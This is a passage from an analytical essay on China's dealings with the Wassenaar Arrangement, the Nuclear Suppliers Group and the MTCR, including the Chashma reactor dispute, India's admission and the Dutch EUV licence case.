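The Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* lists the 33 founders, including all 17 CoCom members, the six countries that had cooperated with CoCom, and Russia and seven other countries from the former Soviet bloc. Holum told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the targets of CoCom were now members of Wassenaar. That was true of Russia and Eastern Europe but not of China, the largest of the old targets still outside.

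Reinsch said that Wassenaar had also inherited a long list of controlled goods, which CoCom had chosen to stop the Soviet Union from improving "its weapons and its high-tech industries". The reference to industries helps China's case, because it means that a regime that promised not to impede civilian trade began with a list drawn up partly to hold back an adversary's economy. But Reinsch called the list out of date, and members were already cutting it. According to GAO, half of the changes they adopted for chip-making equipment and materials between 1997 and 2000 loosened or removed controls, and a third added new ones.

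The members did not carry CoCom's veto over to Wassenaar. Holum and Reinsch first told the Senate that the United States had not tried to keep it, because consultations had shown that trying would be hopeless. Reinsch then corrected himself, saying that American negotiators had repeatedly proposed a veto in various forms in 1993 and 1994 and that the allies had refused. The allies feared that Washington would use it to impose its own sanctions on countries such as Iran, Cuba, India and Pakistan. Gaffney instead blamed the Clinton administration for sending officials who disliked export controls to argue for keeping them, though he accepted that the allies wanted CoCom to end. By 2000 even the administration had doubts about a veto, because Russia could have used one against American sales to partners in Asia and the Middle East.

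CoCom's declared target also disappeared. An informal understanding about four states, none of them China, replaced it, and not all members observed it. The claim that Wassenaar is CoCom's successor is therefore accurate about where its founders and first list came from. But Wassenaar neither named China as a destination nor gave members a veto, the two features that had made CoCom an embargo on China. In 1998 the United States could only complain about the German machine that went to Hebei, whereas under CoCom its objection could have blocked the sale.

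## China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group and its conduct inside

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in May 2004. It had long criticised the export control regimes as cartels that preserved Western countries' technological lead, according to the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*. Like Wassenaar, the NSG writes rules for countries that have no vote in it, which Chinese officials object to on principle. China's decision to join shows that it could set this objection aside.

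The charge that Wassenaar descends from a Western embargo on communist states does not, however, apply to the NSG. Nuclear exporters set up the NSG after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and showed that a country could use civilian technology to make weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its seven founders, and Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany joined within a few years.

### From the first bomb to the Zangger Committee

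After its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China denounced the superpowers' nuclear monopoly and asserted its own right to nuclear weapons. According to Zhao, this statement seems to have set the tone of Chinese policy for the next two decades. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, in 1984 and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1992. It entered the NPT as one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, along with the United States, Russia, Britain and France. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections.

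The United States suggested that China join a supplier group. The two countries had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but American companies could not export under it until the president certified China's conduct on non-proliferation. By 1994 American officials thought that China was taking non-proliferation more seriously, and they offered to put the agreement into effect if China took certain steps. In 1995 they proposed joining either the NSG or the Zangger Committee as one of those steps. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, gave this history to Congress at a May 2004 hearing, published as the House Committee on International Relations' *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004).

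The Zangger Committee, which dates from 1971, interprets the NPT's clause on nuclear exports. It keeps a "trigger list" of materials and equipment that members may sell only if the IAEA can inspect the plant that receives them. The NSG requires the buyer to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. Wolf said China chose Zangger "for an obvious reason": it was supplying Pakistan with a power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab province. Pakistan accepted inspection of the reactor but not of its entire nuclear programme, so the sale met Zangger's condition but not the NSG's.

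China joined the Zangger Committee in October 1997. Zhao calls this China's first full participation in an international body that writes export control rules. If Wolf was right about why China made this choice, its difficulty with the NSG in the 1990s had less to do with supplier groups in general than with one rule that would have lost it a customer.

Meanwhile, China was writing its own nuclear export rules. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fact Sheet:China* (2004) lists September 1997 regulations on nuclear exports and June 1998 regulations on nuclear dual-use items. The 1997 regulations barred any help to facilities outside IAEA inspection and allowed only government-designated companies to export.

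American negotiators wanted the dual-use rules before a summit in October 1997, and the Chinese side replied that it could not draw up a list so quickly. Dick Stratford, a State Department official, suggested using the NSG's list, which already existed in Chinese because the IAEA had published it. The Chinese negotiators said they could not slavishly copy others. But Wolf told the committee that when China's list came out the next year, its entries matched the NSG's "right down to the indentations".

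China therefore controlled the same items as the NSG about six years before it joined, but it had not adopted the NSG's condition on buyers. Lucas's *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists the three principles that China applied to its nuclear exports before joining. The buyer had to use the goods peacefully, accept IAEA safeguards, and get China's approval before passing them on, all of which Pakistan could do at Chashma.

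### Full-scope safeguards and their price

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting checks the IAEA uses to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They can apply to a single plant. At Chashma, inspectors can check the reactor and its fuel but have no access to the facilities where Pakistan makes material for bombs. Full-scope safeguards cover every nuclear facility in a country, so requiring them in effect rules out sales to a state with a military programme, as the World Politics Review's *Understanding U.S. Policy on China-Pakistan Nuclear Deal* explains.

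The NSG has required full-scope safeguards since 1992, and only a consensus of its members can waive the rule for a particular buyer, according to the World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship*. The reasoning is that a civilian reactor can help a weapons programme even if inspectors watch it closely, because the buyer's engineers gain experience and its government can spend its own resources elsewhere. The rule also rewards countries that have given up nuclear weapons by reserving nuclear trade for them.

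The rule did not restrict China's own imports, because it governs sales to countries that the NPT does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states. China could therefore buy reactors without opening its military plants to inspectors. By 2004 it had voluntarily placed nine facilities under IAEA safeguards. But the rule would require China to stop making new reactor deals with Pakistan, a close partner that was unlikely to open its weapons programme to inspectors.

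The NSG eased this burden by allowing new members to complete contracts they had signed before joining, an exemption known as the grandfather clause. In the spring of 2002, Wolf, then chair of the NSG, said in his outreach report that China had asked how the group treated existing contracts. Chinese diplomats in Vienna asked again in the autumn of 2003. Wolf took the questions as a sign that China was serious about joining. They also show that the grandfather clause was the part of the rules that mattered most to China.

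### The application and the debate in Washington

China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) on 26 January 2004. It promised to follow the group's guidelines and lists once admitted, and told the IAEA the same. It also said it would write full-scope safeguards into its national law, or impose them by government decree if legislation took too long. In March the NSG's chairman told members that China had taken all the steps necessary for them to consider its application.

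Thirty of the group's 40 members had replied by mid-May. Nine supported China's admission, including the United States, Russia and South Korea. The other 21, all EU countries, wanted to discuss China together with three other applicants, Estonia, Lithuania and Malta, because Russia was hesitating to admit the two Baltic states. Wolf gave no indication that the Europeans opposed China.

On 4 May 2004, China agreed to build Pakistan a second reactor, Chashma-2, while its application to the group was pending. Members of the House committee questioned Wolf about the deal two weeks later. Nick Smith, a Republican, found it disturbing that China would flout the group's principles just before joining. Gary Ackerman, a Democrat, asked whether the State Department had seen the contract that supposedly qualified for the exemption. Wolf said that it had asked China for full information but, as far as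 he knew, not for the contract. Ackerman replied that China should have to show the contract, just as someone who claims to have a warrant to enter a house should have to produce it.

Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that China might later justify further reactors as "follow on contracts", and he wanted a written and exclusive list of what the Pakistan deal covered before the NSG admitted China. Wolf said that China had promised to tell the group the details of Chashma-2, which the guidelines did not yet require. He also thought China would be an easier member than Russia, which had caused difficulties in the NSG to protect its nuclear trade with India. He said that protecting such supply relationships was "not an issue for China".

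The lawmakers also doubted that membership would change China's behaviour, since Russia was a member and, in their view, still had a poor record. Wolf conceded that the NSG was a political commitment without the force of a treaty, but he argued that China would have to answer to several dozen governments instead of one, and that its officials would regularly hear other suppliers' views.

Wolf also refused to make admission depend on China's conduct in other fields. The United States had imposed sanctions on Chinese entities in April 2004, mostly over goods unrelated to nuclear technology, and he acknowledged that Chinese companies were still selling missile and chemical items to Iran. He argued that adding these issues at the last moment would end cooperation on nuclear exports and achieve nothing on the other issues. In the 1990s, American officials had cited Chinese arms sales to Iran and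 Pakistan as a reason not to invite China into Wassenaar, but in the NSG they judged China mainly by its nuclear record, which had improved.

A week after the hearing, the NSG met in Sweden and admitted all four applicants, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Questions U.S. Support for China Joining Nuclear Group*.

### The dispute over Chashma-3 and Chashma-4

Members disputed two later reactors at the same site. In April 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told the Senate what China had said it would continue to supply to Pakistan under the grandfather clause. Hibbs (2011), in *Condoleezza Rice and Germany on the Sino-Pakistan Deal*, quotes her list:

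- fuel and lifetime support for Chashma-1 and Chashma-2;
- heavy water and safety services for a power plant in Karachi;
- fuel and safety services for two research reactors.

The list included no new power reactors. Rice added that China would need the group's agreement to supply more, and that she did not believe members would give it. People who were present when China joined gave the same account to Mark Hibbs, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

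For several years China did not build the extra reactors that Pakistan wanted. Then, in September 2008, the United States persuaded the NSG to exempt India from the full-scope rule, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. China could have blocked the decision but accepted it. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs 2011) reports that Chinese officials told the group they favoured the exemption on the principle of "non-discrimination". Pakistan soon demanded the same treatment.

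Hibbs found the first Chinese confirmation of the new project in March 2010, on a display panel at a nuclear industry exhibition in Beijing. The panel showed two more reactors at Chashma among the construction plans of a subsidiary of China National Nuclear Corporation, the leading state nuclear company. The Washington Times (2010) reported that ten NSG members asked China to explain the deal at the group's annual meeting in New Zealand that June. China answered that its present and future nuclear trade would comply with its commitments, but did not explain how.

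That September, China gave a more specific defence in a government declaration. It said that its 2003 agreement with Pakistan covered both reactors, which would make them old business, like Chashma-2. Germany accepted this and told its parliament in 2011 that China could supply the reactors without violating the guidelines.

The United States did not accept China's case for supplying the reactors to Pakistan. In March 2011 Robert Blake, an assistant secretary of state, called the project "inconsistent" with China's NSG commitments (Varma 2011, *US slams Chinese nuclear help for Pakistan*). American officials thought China should ask NSG members for an exemption, as the United States had done for India. At the group's 2011 meeting in the Netherlands, the United States and European countries expressed concern and asked for more information. A diplomat who attended told The Express Tribune that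 China considered the reactors grandfathered and felt no need to go further (*West queries China over Pakistan nuclear ties*). According to Hibbs, members did not come close to agreeing with China's claim.

The claim is weak on the available evidence. China seems to have given a list in 2004 that left out the reactors, and the 2003 agreement was cited only after other governments had objected. Hibbs reasons that if China could have proved its case, the members would have accepted it in 2011. But members keep China's 2004 statement confidential, so outsiders cannot compare it with Rice's version. Germany, which was already a member when China made the statement, reached the opposite conclusion from Washington.

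China also had an argument about fairness. Hibbs (2010), in *The Breach*, wrote that China had kept to the NSG's rules after joining and that Washington had started changing them. On this view, China could reasonably expect the United States to accept a sale to Pakistan in return. The comparison with India is incomplete because the members had approved India's exemption by consensus, while China never asked for one for Pakistan. Asking would have undercut China's position that it did not need permission, and any member could have blocked the request.

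China's foreign ministry said it had invited the IAEA to apply safeguards to the reactor project, according to The Express Tribune's *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal*. The disagreement was about safeguards on the rest of Pakistan's nuclear programme.

The NSG could not stop the sale. Hibbs thought in 2010 that Washington could either ask China to leave or grudgingly accept the exports. He argued against expulsion because China was then building 60 percent of the world's new reactors and, outside the group, would be free to ignore other exporters' concerns. China stayed, and by 2013 it was using the same earlier agreement to justify its continuing nuclear exports to Pakistan (Hibbs 2013), which proved Lantos right about the follow-on contracts. The full-scope rule had delayed China's reactor trade with Pakistan for some years and made it diplomatically awkward, but had not ended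 it.

### India's application and China's view of its own role

India already had its trade exemption when it applied for full membership in 2016. Pakistan applied the same year. Hibbs (2016) pointed out that admitting either country would have been unprecedented, because all 48 members were parties to the NPT. China opposed India's admission. It insisted that new members belong to the NPT, and argued that if the group admitted India without this, Pakistan should be able to join the same way.

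India cannot easily meet that standard. The NPT recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a weapon before a cut-off date in the 1960s, so India would have to disarm to join. China's condition therefore amounts to a refusal for India unless the members agree on another route. Because the NSG decides by consensus, China can keep India out on its own. China has no such power in Wassenaar, which India has joined.

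The position fits China's long-standing emphasis on treaties, but it also serves other interests. India is China's rival and Pakistan its partner, and as a member India could veto any later proposal to admit Pakistan or exempt it from the full-scope rule. China's reactor sales to Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT, make it harder to see the treaty as China's only concern. The 2008 exemption concerned only what others could sell to India, which may explain why China tolerated it but resists giving India a vote.

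Like China, New Zealand, Ireland and Austria objected to admitting a country outside the NPT. India's and Pakistan's applications were still undecided when Hibbs (2024) reviewed them in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* Several important suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific did not want to admit either country at that point, although some officially supported India in principle.

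The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2024) says that strengthening the NPT should be the "goal and criterion" of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's work. The ministry takes credit for getting members to hold serious discussions about participation, which it describes in general terms without naming India. It also says that China supports revising the guidelines and lists to address risks from new technology while protecting peaceful nuclear trade.

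*China's Export Controls* (2021), a government white paper published in China Daily, gives more detail on compliance. According to the paper, China helps draw up the NSG's control lists, shares information with other members, and updates its national lists in line with the NSG's. After joining, it amended its regulations to require any country importing nuclear materials from China to accept comprehensive (full-scope) safeguards first. Neither document's passage on the NSG mentions the Chashma reactors, which China could reconcile with that rule only by treating them as commitments that predated it.

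The ministry also says that all countries, especially developing ones, should have a guaranteed right to take part in making export control rules. This is hard to reconcile with keeping India out of the NSG. China would presumably answer that the NPT is open to everyone and that India chose not to join.

### Why China could join

*China's National Defense in 2004* (China Daily, 2004), the government's defence white paper from the year China was admitted, says that the spread of weapons of mass destruction harms "China's own security" as well as world peace. That is a documented motive for supporting non-proliferation, but it does not explain why China joined the NSG in particular. When Ackerman asked what China would get out of membership, Wolf gave his own view and then said that he could not answer for China. Most explanations of China's decision are therefore inferences from its interests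 and conduct.

China's status as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT probably made it easier to join the NSG. China could present the group as support for a treaty that it had already joined and that recognised this status. The ministry still describes the NPT as the group's criterion, but no Chinese statement gives this as the reason for applying. Belonging to a related treaty would not have been enough by itself, since China is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention but has not joined the Australia Group. One difference is that the chemical convention gives China no special status. Sha Zukang complained that the Australia Group's members added controls to those of a treaty. The same complaint could have applied to the NSG, whose full-scope rule went beyond what the NPT required of exporters, but China evidently found that addition tolerable.

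China may have done so because the rule mainly burdened other countries. By 2004 China exported reactors and, as a buyer, had little reason to fear the NSG's conditions. The main restriction it had faced, the American refusal to export under the 1985 agreement, was Washington's own policy. In Wassenaar's fields, by contrast, China bought goods on the control list, such as chip-making equipment. This difference is well documented, but that it decided China's policy is an inference.

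The evidence that China joined for commercial benefit is better for the 1990s than for 2004. Wolf's testimony shows that the United States offered nuclear trade if China tightened its export controls and joined one of the two groups. China did both, and by 2010 American companies were deeply involved in its civilian nuclear programme, according to Hibbs. Trade was therefore a documented American inducement for China to join Zangger, and probably a Chinese motive. In 2004 Wolf said only that NSG membership would allow China to go on cooperating with other members on civilian nuclear power, and he denied that American hopes of selling reactors had influenced Washington's support. Membership also cost China new sales to Pakistan. In his Arms Control Association article, Anupam Srivastava of the University of Georgia described China's approach to non-proliferation as bargaining, in which it complied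 narrowly and for tactical reasons, and cited the Chashma-2 agreement, which China made while its application was pending.

Wolf thought the most important thing China would gain was a voice in the group, because the NSG was the main body setting rules for nuclear trade. China's later conduct supports his view to some extent, since China has helped revise the lists and has used the consensus rule against India. But the dispute over India's membership came 12 years after China joined, and China's later use of this power does not prove that it applied in order to get it. Chinese officials' calls for wider participation in rule-making are closer to a stated motive, though the clearest of them date from long after 2004.

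Of the five factors, the consent of the other members is the best documented. It was a condition of entry rather than a motive. The United States had suggested NSG membership to China since 1995, and the group had courted China through its outreach programme since 1997. At their 2003 meeting in Busan, South Korea, the members agreed by consensus to pursue China's admission, months before China applied. Wolf believed that they would probably have accepted China even if the United States had stayed neutral. China's willingness to join would not have been enough without this support. China also applied to the MTCR, but that regime's members failed to agree on its application in 2004.

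## Talks without an application, 2004 to 2018

In the first half of 2004 China was in contact with all four export control regimes. It applied to the NSG in January and to the MTCR in September. It held five rounds of talks with the Wassenaar Arrangement over four and a half years, but China's official accounts of the talks mention no application. Writers disagree about whether China stayed out by choice or because the members would not have accepted it.

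### Five rounds of dialogue

China's foreign ministry dates the rounds to April 2004, May 2005, June 2006, December 2007 and November 2008. It describes them as exchanges of views on export controls for conventional arms and dual-use goods, in which each side learned from the other's experience. A 2005 white paper, reproduced by China Daily as *Full text of White Paper on Arms Control*, places the first two rounds in Vienna. They covered the principles of export control, the control list and "the best practice", meaning advice on how to run a control system. After the second round, the two sides agreed to hold regular dialogues, and they met at intervals of 11 to 18 months.

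Wassenaar members hold similar meetings with other non-members. Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008) reproduces a leaked American report of a May 2008 meeting with Israel. Officials from three Israeli ministries described Israel's new defence export law to about 15 member governments, while Russia and Britain stayed away. Later that year the members added the United Arab Emirates and Chile to their outreach programme. Such talks help members persuade other exporters to adopt similar controls, and they can go on for years without anyone negotiating membership.

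The Chinese government's descriptions of the talks support this reading. By the time of its 2021 white paper, China had held five rounds of dialogue with Wassenaar and five with the MTCR. According to the text in China Daily, the MTCR rounds focused on China's accession as well as on control systems, lists and enforcement. The paper describes the Wassenaar rounds as in-depth dialogue on control principles and related matters.

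It is unclear why the rounds stopped after 2008, and the ministry gives no reason. Weeks after the last round, the members held their plenary and approved the outreach agenda for 2009 without changes, according to a leaked American cable. The cable mentions no decision to end the talks with China. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2010) still said that China would strengthen its dialogue with the regimes. Contact continued in other forms. Vienna hosted a seminar on dialogue between China and Wassenaar in June 2014, and a diplomat there told the South China Morning Post in 2026 that China took part in regular briefings.

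China may simply have lost interest. Zhao thought it seemed less keen on joining Wassenaar, the MTCR and the Australia Group after the mid-2000s. At about the time the rounds ended, China also changed how it voted on the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code under which states are open with one another about their ballistic missiles. It voted for UN resolutions supporting the code in 2004, 2005 and 2008, then abstained on every one from 2010 to 2020 (Bondaz, Liu and Maitre, *The Hague Code of Conduct and China*, 2021). This suggests that China became less interested in such arrangements generally, rather than objecting to Wassenaar in particular, though the matching dates could be a coincidence.

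### The application to the missile regime

The MTCR restricts exports of missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres, along with the technology to build them. Seven Western governments and allies founded it in 1987. According to Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, they saw China as one of the countries to which they should strictly control exports. By the early 1990s China had also supplied restricted missiles, parts or technology to Pakistan, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria, and by 2004 the United States had imposed sanctions ten times. China applied to join the MTCR even though its founders had treated China as a target. No one has shown that Wassenaar's founders did the same.

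China's foreign minister, Li Zhaoxing, wrote to the MTCR's chairman in September 2003 that Beijing would consider applying. The two sides met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2004. According to the MTCR (2004), its chairman brought 35 diplomats and experts from 15 member countries, and they compared China's missile export rules with the regime's own control list. A second round followed in Beijing in May. According to the 2005 white paper, the two rounds also covered China's membership, and China officially applied in September 2004.

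Zaborsky, writing just before the members considered the application, thought that China wanted trade concessions and access to space projects. A 1995 agreement had allowed it to launch 15 American-built satellites by the end of 2001. In November 2000, after China issued its strictest missile export policy to date, the State Department promised to discuss an extension. New sanctions in September 2001 ended that prospect, but joining the MTCR might have revived it. China also hoped to take part in the International Space Station and to be recognized as a full market economy, which would have helped its exporters fight dumping charges. This is Zaborsky's reading of what China could bargain for, not a list that Beijing published.

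The missile regime's members met in Seoul from 6 to 8 October 2004 and did not publicly mention China's application. An American official told Arms Control Today that members had not reached consensus because they doubted that China would live up to the regime's standards on export controls and conduct (*Missile Regime Puts Off China*, 2004). "They're not there yet," he said. In the preceding weeks, the United States had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies and accused one of them of spreading missile technology. Ten other countries, including Romania and Kazakhstan, also failed to gain admission.

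SpaceNews reports that MTCR members agreed in Seoul to review China's application a year later, but avoided actively discussing it when they met in Spain in September 2005. The United States continued to complain about China's conduct. The Washington Times (2011) describes a leaked State Department cable, written for the MTCR's 2009 meeting in Rio de Janeiro, that referred three times to China's "lack of political will" to stop missile transfers. Bondaz and colleagues find that most of China's known or alleged direct transfers after 1994 stayed within the MTCR's formal limits, but they also find substantial evidence of selective sales of components and technology.

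The failure in Seoul apparently made an application to Wassenaar less likely. According to the South China Morning Post, a 2015 report by Saferworld, a non-governmental organisation, found a sense among "Chinese policy elites" that the prospects of an application were "slim" until the MTCR admitted China. This is a second-hand account of opinion, not policy, but the reasoning makes sense. Many governments belong to both regimes, and one of Wassenaar's admission criteria is whether the applicant adheres to the MTCR's policies and control list, so China could expect the same objections if it applied to Wassenaar.

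Chinese attitudes hardened gradually. Bondaz and colleagues describe a debate between 2006 and 2013 in which many Chinese academics argued for stronger export controls at home. Some saw them as a way for China to win international acceptance, and two scholars at Xiangtan University recommended learning from the EU's rules on dual-use trade. But by 2012, Ren Yuanzhe of China Foreign Affairs University was writing that the MTCR mainly served the interests of developed Western countries, especially the United States. Bondaz and colleagues attribute this growing cynicism to the failed application.

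### Whether China sought membership

A country can seek membership by applying or, less formally, by telling members that it would like to join and asking how they would respond. Much of the disagreement about China and Wassenaar comes from confusing the two.

The Vienna diplomat told the South China Morning Post that China had "never actually applied for membership", which is the most direct statement on the question. Because the diplomat is anonymous, readers cannot judge how much he or she knew about earlier years. But the claim is consistent with Chinese official documents. The white papers of 2005 and 2021 and the ministry's 2010 overview all mention China's application to the MTCR, but describe only dialogue, contact and exchanges with Wassenaar. Beijing publicised the MTCR application even though it was unsuccessful, which makes it less likely that it kept quiet about a failed application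 to Wassenaar.

The American cable on the December 2008 plenary is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its section on participation discusses one application, from Cyprus. If China had applied during its four years of talks and was still waiting for an answer, the diplomats would probably have mentioned it. But the cable covers only one meeting, so it cannot rule out an application at another time.

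*Looking In and Looking Out* (Pan 2018) is the main evidence on the other side. It examines American, Russian and Chinese explanations of why China is not a member, and concludes that China was willing to join "at various junctures" but the members did not accept it because it could not meet the requirements. China then became frustrated by "repeated failures" and gradually lost interest. The abstract does not date these failures or say whether any of them involved a formal application. A formal application would contradict the diplomat, but both accounts can be true if Chinese officials only asked about their chances and received discouraging answers.

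Zhao also writes that China was willing to join both the MTCR and Wassenaar around 2004. For the MTCR he cites the foreign minister's letter and the application, but for Wassenaar he cites a ministry statement that China was "open to dialogues and exchanges" and the first three rounds of talks. These show interest in the regime, but not necessarily in joining it.

Giovanna Maletta and Fei Su of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in 2026 that China joined the NSG and "has also sought membership of the other regimes". That is true of the MTCR, but they give no date or document for an approach to Wassenaar or the Australia Group. The remark is brief background in an analysis of China's own export controls. It does not outweigh the diplomat's denial, though it could be correct if Maletta and Su meant informal approaches.

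On this evidence, China probably never submitted a formal application to Wassenaar, and some of its officials were probably interested in joining in the mid-2000s. This does not show that Beijing decided never to apply, since a government can leave such a question open for years, particularly when it expects a refusal.

### Why China remained outside

Pan's explanation, that China did not meet the criteria, is strongest for the early years. American officials said in 1995 that China fell short, and still thought so in 2000. By 2004 China had issued new export regulations and satisfied the members of the NSG, but the refusal in Seoul shows that some governments still doubted its controls on missiles. Pan also notes that China's export control system was still developing in 2018. Yet the criteria are not binding and did not keep Russia out, so they cannot fully explain China's absence.

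The expectation of a veto better explains why China did not apply. A single member's objection can keep a country out, as it did with Cyprus. At the 2008 plenary France, speaking for the EU, argued for admitting Cyprus, and only Turkey objected. Greece asked the objecting state to join the consensus or explain itself, but Turkey did not reply, and Cyprus is still outside 18 years later. According to SIPRI's yearbook for 2016, all the export control regimes had trouble admitting new members for the same reason.

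China had more potential opponents than Cyprus did. The Vienna diplomat said that the United States, Japan, South Korea and Russia might have different views on a Chinese application. Some governments would also have had a practical reason to refuse, because China, as a member, could have blocked new Wassenaar controls on the equipment it wanted to buy. Zaborsky described a similar worry among MTCR members, that a powerful country with its own opinion on important questions could paralyse a body that works by consensus. Wassenaar's members are not known to have courted China as the NSG's had, and after Seoul China had reason not to risk another public failure. No Chinese official is on record as giving this reason, so it is an inference, but the opinion that Saferworld reported supports it.

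Pan also considers China's exports of weapons and advanced products to countries outside Wassenaar. As a member, China could have continued these sales, but it would have had to report arms transfers to a group that includes the United States and Japan, and answer questions about them. Poland faced such questions at the 2008 plenary. Russia, which had just fought a war with Georgia, complained that Poland and others had sold Georgia excessive quantities of arms, singling out Poland's portable anti-aircraft missiles. Poland replied that the sale was legitimate and had followed strict procedures. Russia then claimed that such missiles had reached armed groups outside state control, and Poland did not respond. The exchange was unpleasant, but nobody could punish Poland or reverse the sale.

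Such scrutiny might still have bothered Beijing. Bondaz and colleagues found that China avoids the Hague missile code, which is not very restrictive, partly to keep its capabilities secret. The comparison is imperfect because the code covers a country's own missiles and launches, while Wassenaar covers exports. Russia, another large arms exporter, evidently finds Wassenaar's reporting tolerable. A wish to protect arms sales may have made membership less attractive to China, but it was probably not decisive by itself.

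The benefits of membership were also small, and Pan thinks they shrank as Chinese industry developed. Chinese factories could already buy modern chip-making equipment from members in the early 2000s. Joining a regime did not guarantee better access either, as two of Zaborsky's examples from the MTCR show. Brazil joined hoping for space technology, but the United States pressed Brazil to curb its rocket programme instead of helping to improve it. In 1998 the State Department suspended Sea Launch, a commercial project to launch rockets from a floating platform, for a couple of months. The department also fined Boeing $10 million for allegedly breaking export rules when it shared technology with its Russian and Ukrainian partners, whose governments belonged to the MTCR.

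China nevertheless applied to the MTCR, where it could hope to gain satellite launches and other concessions. No source describes a comparable offer connected with Wassenaar. Membership would have given China a say in the rules, which should have appealed to a government that complains of having none. But about 40 governments would first have had to agree to admit it, and China could use the regime's most practical product without joining.

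That product is the control lists, which Wassenaar publishes online. The Chinese foreign ministry says China has drawn on the lists and best practices of Wassenaar and the other regimes. In 2024 China's justice ministry said some of the dual-use items China controls, including drones, "come from the Wassenaar Arrangement list". Maletta and Su find that reforms since 2020 have made China's lists more detailed and brought them closer to those of Wassenaar and the other regimes, although China also controls critical minerals well beyond the regimes' technical limits. The members welcome some of this borrowing. The Vienna diplomat said they wanted non-members to apply strong controls so that exporters everywhere would face a "level playing field". Using the lists as a reference is also one of the criteria for admission, and China has moved closer to meeting that criterion without saying it wants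 to join.

Distrust of the regimes is the explanation closest to what Chinese officials say in public. The South China Morning Post writes that China views Wassenaar as hostile and humiliating, and Pan considers the argument that Western powers use it to deny China advanced technology. Distrust may well explain why Beijing shows little interest now. It is a less convincing explanation for 2004, when China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which it had criticised, and applied to the MTCR, which had treated it as a target. The order of events suggests that the MTCR's refusal to admit China deepened the distrust.

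No single reason explains China's absence throughout the period. In the 1990s, China's export record and weak controls gave the members grounds to exclude it. From 2004, a real chance of public failure and no particular reward for success probably discouraged China from applying. As its industry advanced, it had less to gain from trying again. This explanation is close to Pan's, but it does not assume that China applied and failed.

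### India's admission in 2017

The Wassenaar plenary met in Vienna on 6 and 7 December 2017, and India became the arrangement's 42nd member at the end of that year. SIPRI's yearbook for 2018 records that India also joined the Australia Group, another regime to which China did not belong, in January 2018.

The members admitted India even though it has not joined the NPT, one of the treaties that count towards admission. China has joined the NPT, so India's admission weakens the argument that unmet criteria alone kept China out.

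Beijing's response to India's entry seems to have been muted. The South China Morning Post's account mentions no Chinese protest, whereas China openly opposed India's entry to the NSG. This was probably partly because China had no vote in Wassenaar, so protesting would have achieved nothing and drawn attention to its own absence. China may also have cared less about India joining a group that does not decide who can buy nuclear reactors.

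Admission gave India a vote on future applicants. If China applied to Wassenaar now, it would need the consent of India, which it has kept out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

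## Chip controls and China's charge of a "new COCOM", from 2018

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML, a Dutch company, to sell its most advanced chip-making machine to a customer in China. The machine uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print very narrow circuits on silicon, and no other company makes one. ASML never named the customer, but press reports identified it as Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's biggest chipmaker. By January 2020 ASML had still not shipped the machine, which cost about $150 million. That month Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* described an American campaign to stop the sale.

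### The EUV licence

The South China Morning Post points out that ASML needed a licence because the machine was on the Wassenaar list. The Arrangement leaves licensing to national discretion, so the Dutch government alone decided whether to grant it.

American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US rules required a licence for many high-tech goods shipped to China from third countries if American parts made up more than 25 percent of their value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and, according to one of Reuters' sources, found that it fell below the threshold. Washington therefore had to persuade the Dutch, and the two governments held at least four rounds of talks. Defense Department officials explained the security risks to their Dutch counterparts. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the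 sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on what might happen if China obtained the technology.

ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June. According to Reuters, the Dutch government decided not to renew it shortly after Rutte's visit. WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block ‘sensitive technology’ exports to China* (2020) reports that ASML had applied for a licence in June 2019 and was still waiting for an answer in January 2020. By then the United States and China were both lobbying in public. The American ambassador told a Dutch newspaper that sensitive technology of this kind did "not belong in certain places". The Chinese ambassador told the same paper that the Netherlands was politicising trade under American pressure, and warned that this would harm relations.

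It is hard to say how much the pressure mattered, because Reuters relied on unnamed people familiar with the campaign and the Dutch government would not discuss the case. But a later Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, confirmed on the record that there was pressure. In Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025), he said that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" too.

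Two decades earlier, Washington had protested in vain when Germany let Aixtron sell a chip-making machine to an institute in Hebei. Wassenaar's rules on who decides were the same in both cases, but only the Dutch government ended up doing what Washington wanted. The Wassenaar list still mattered, because without it ASML might not have needed a licence, and Washington would have had no pending Dutch decision to influence.

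### The controls of 2022 and 2023

Wassenaar was the main source of agreed chip controls when the US government began planning broader ones. The US Semiconductor Industry Association told it in January 2022 that most of the chip-related items controlled by the regimes were on Wassenaar's dual-use list (SIA 2022).

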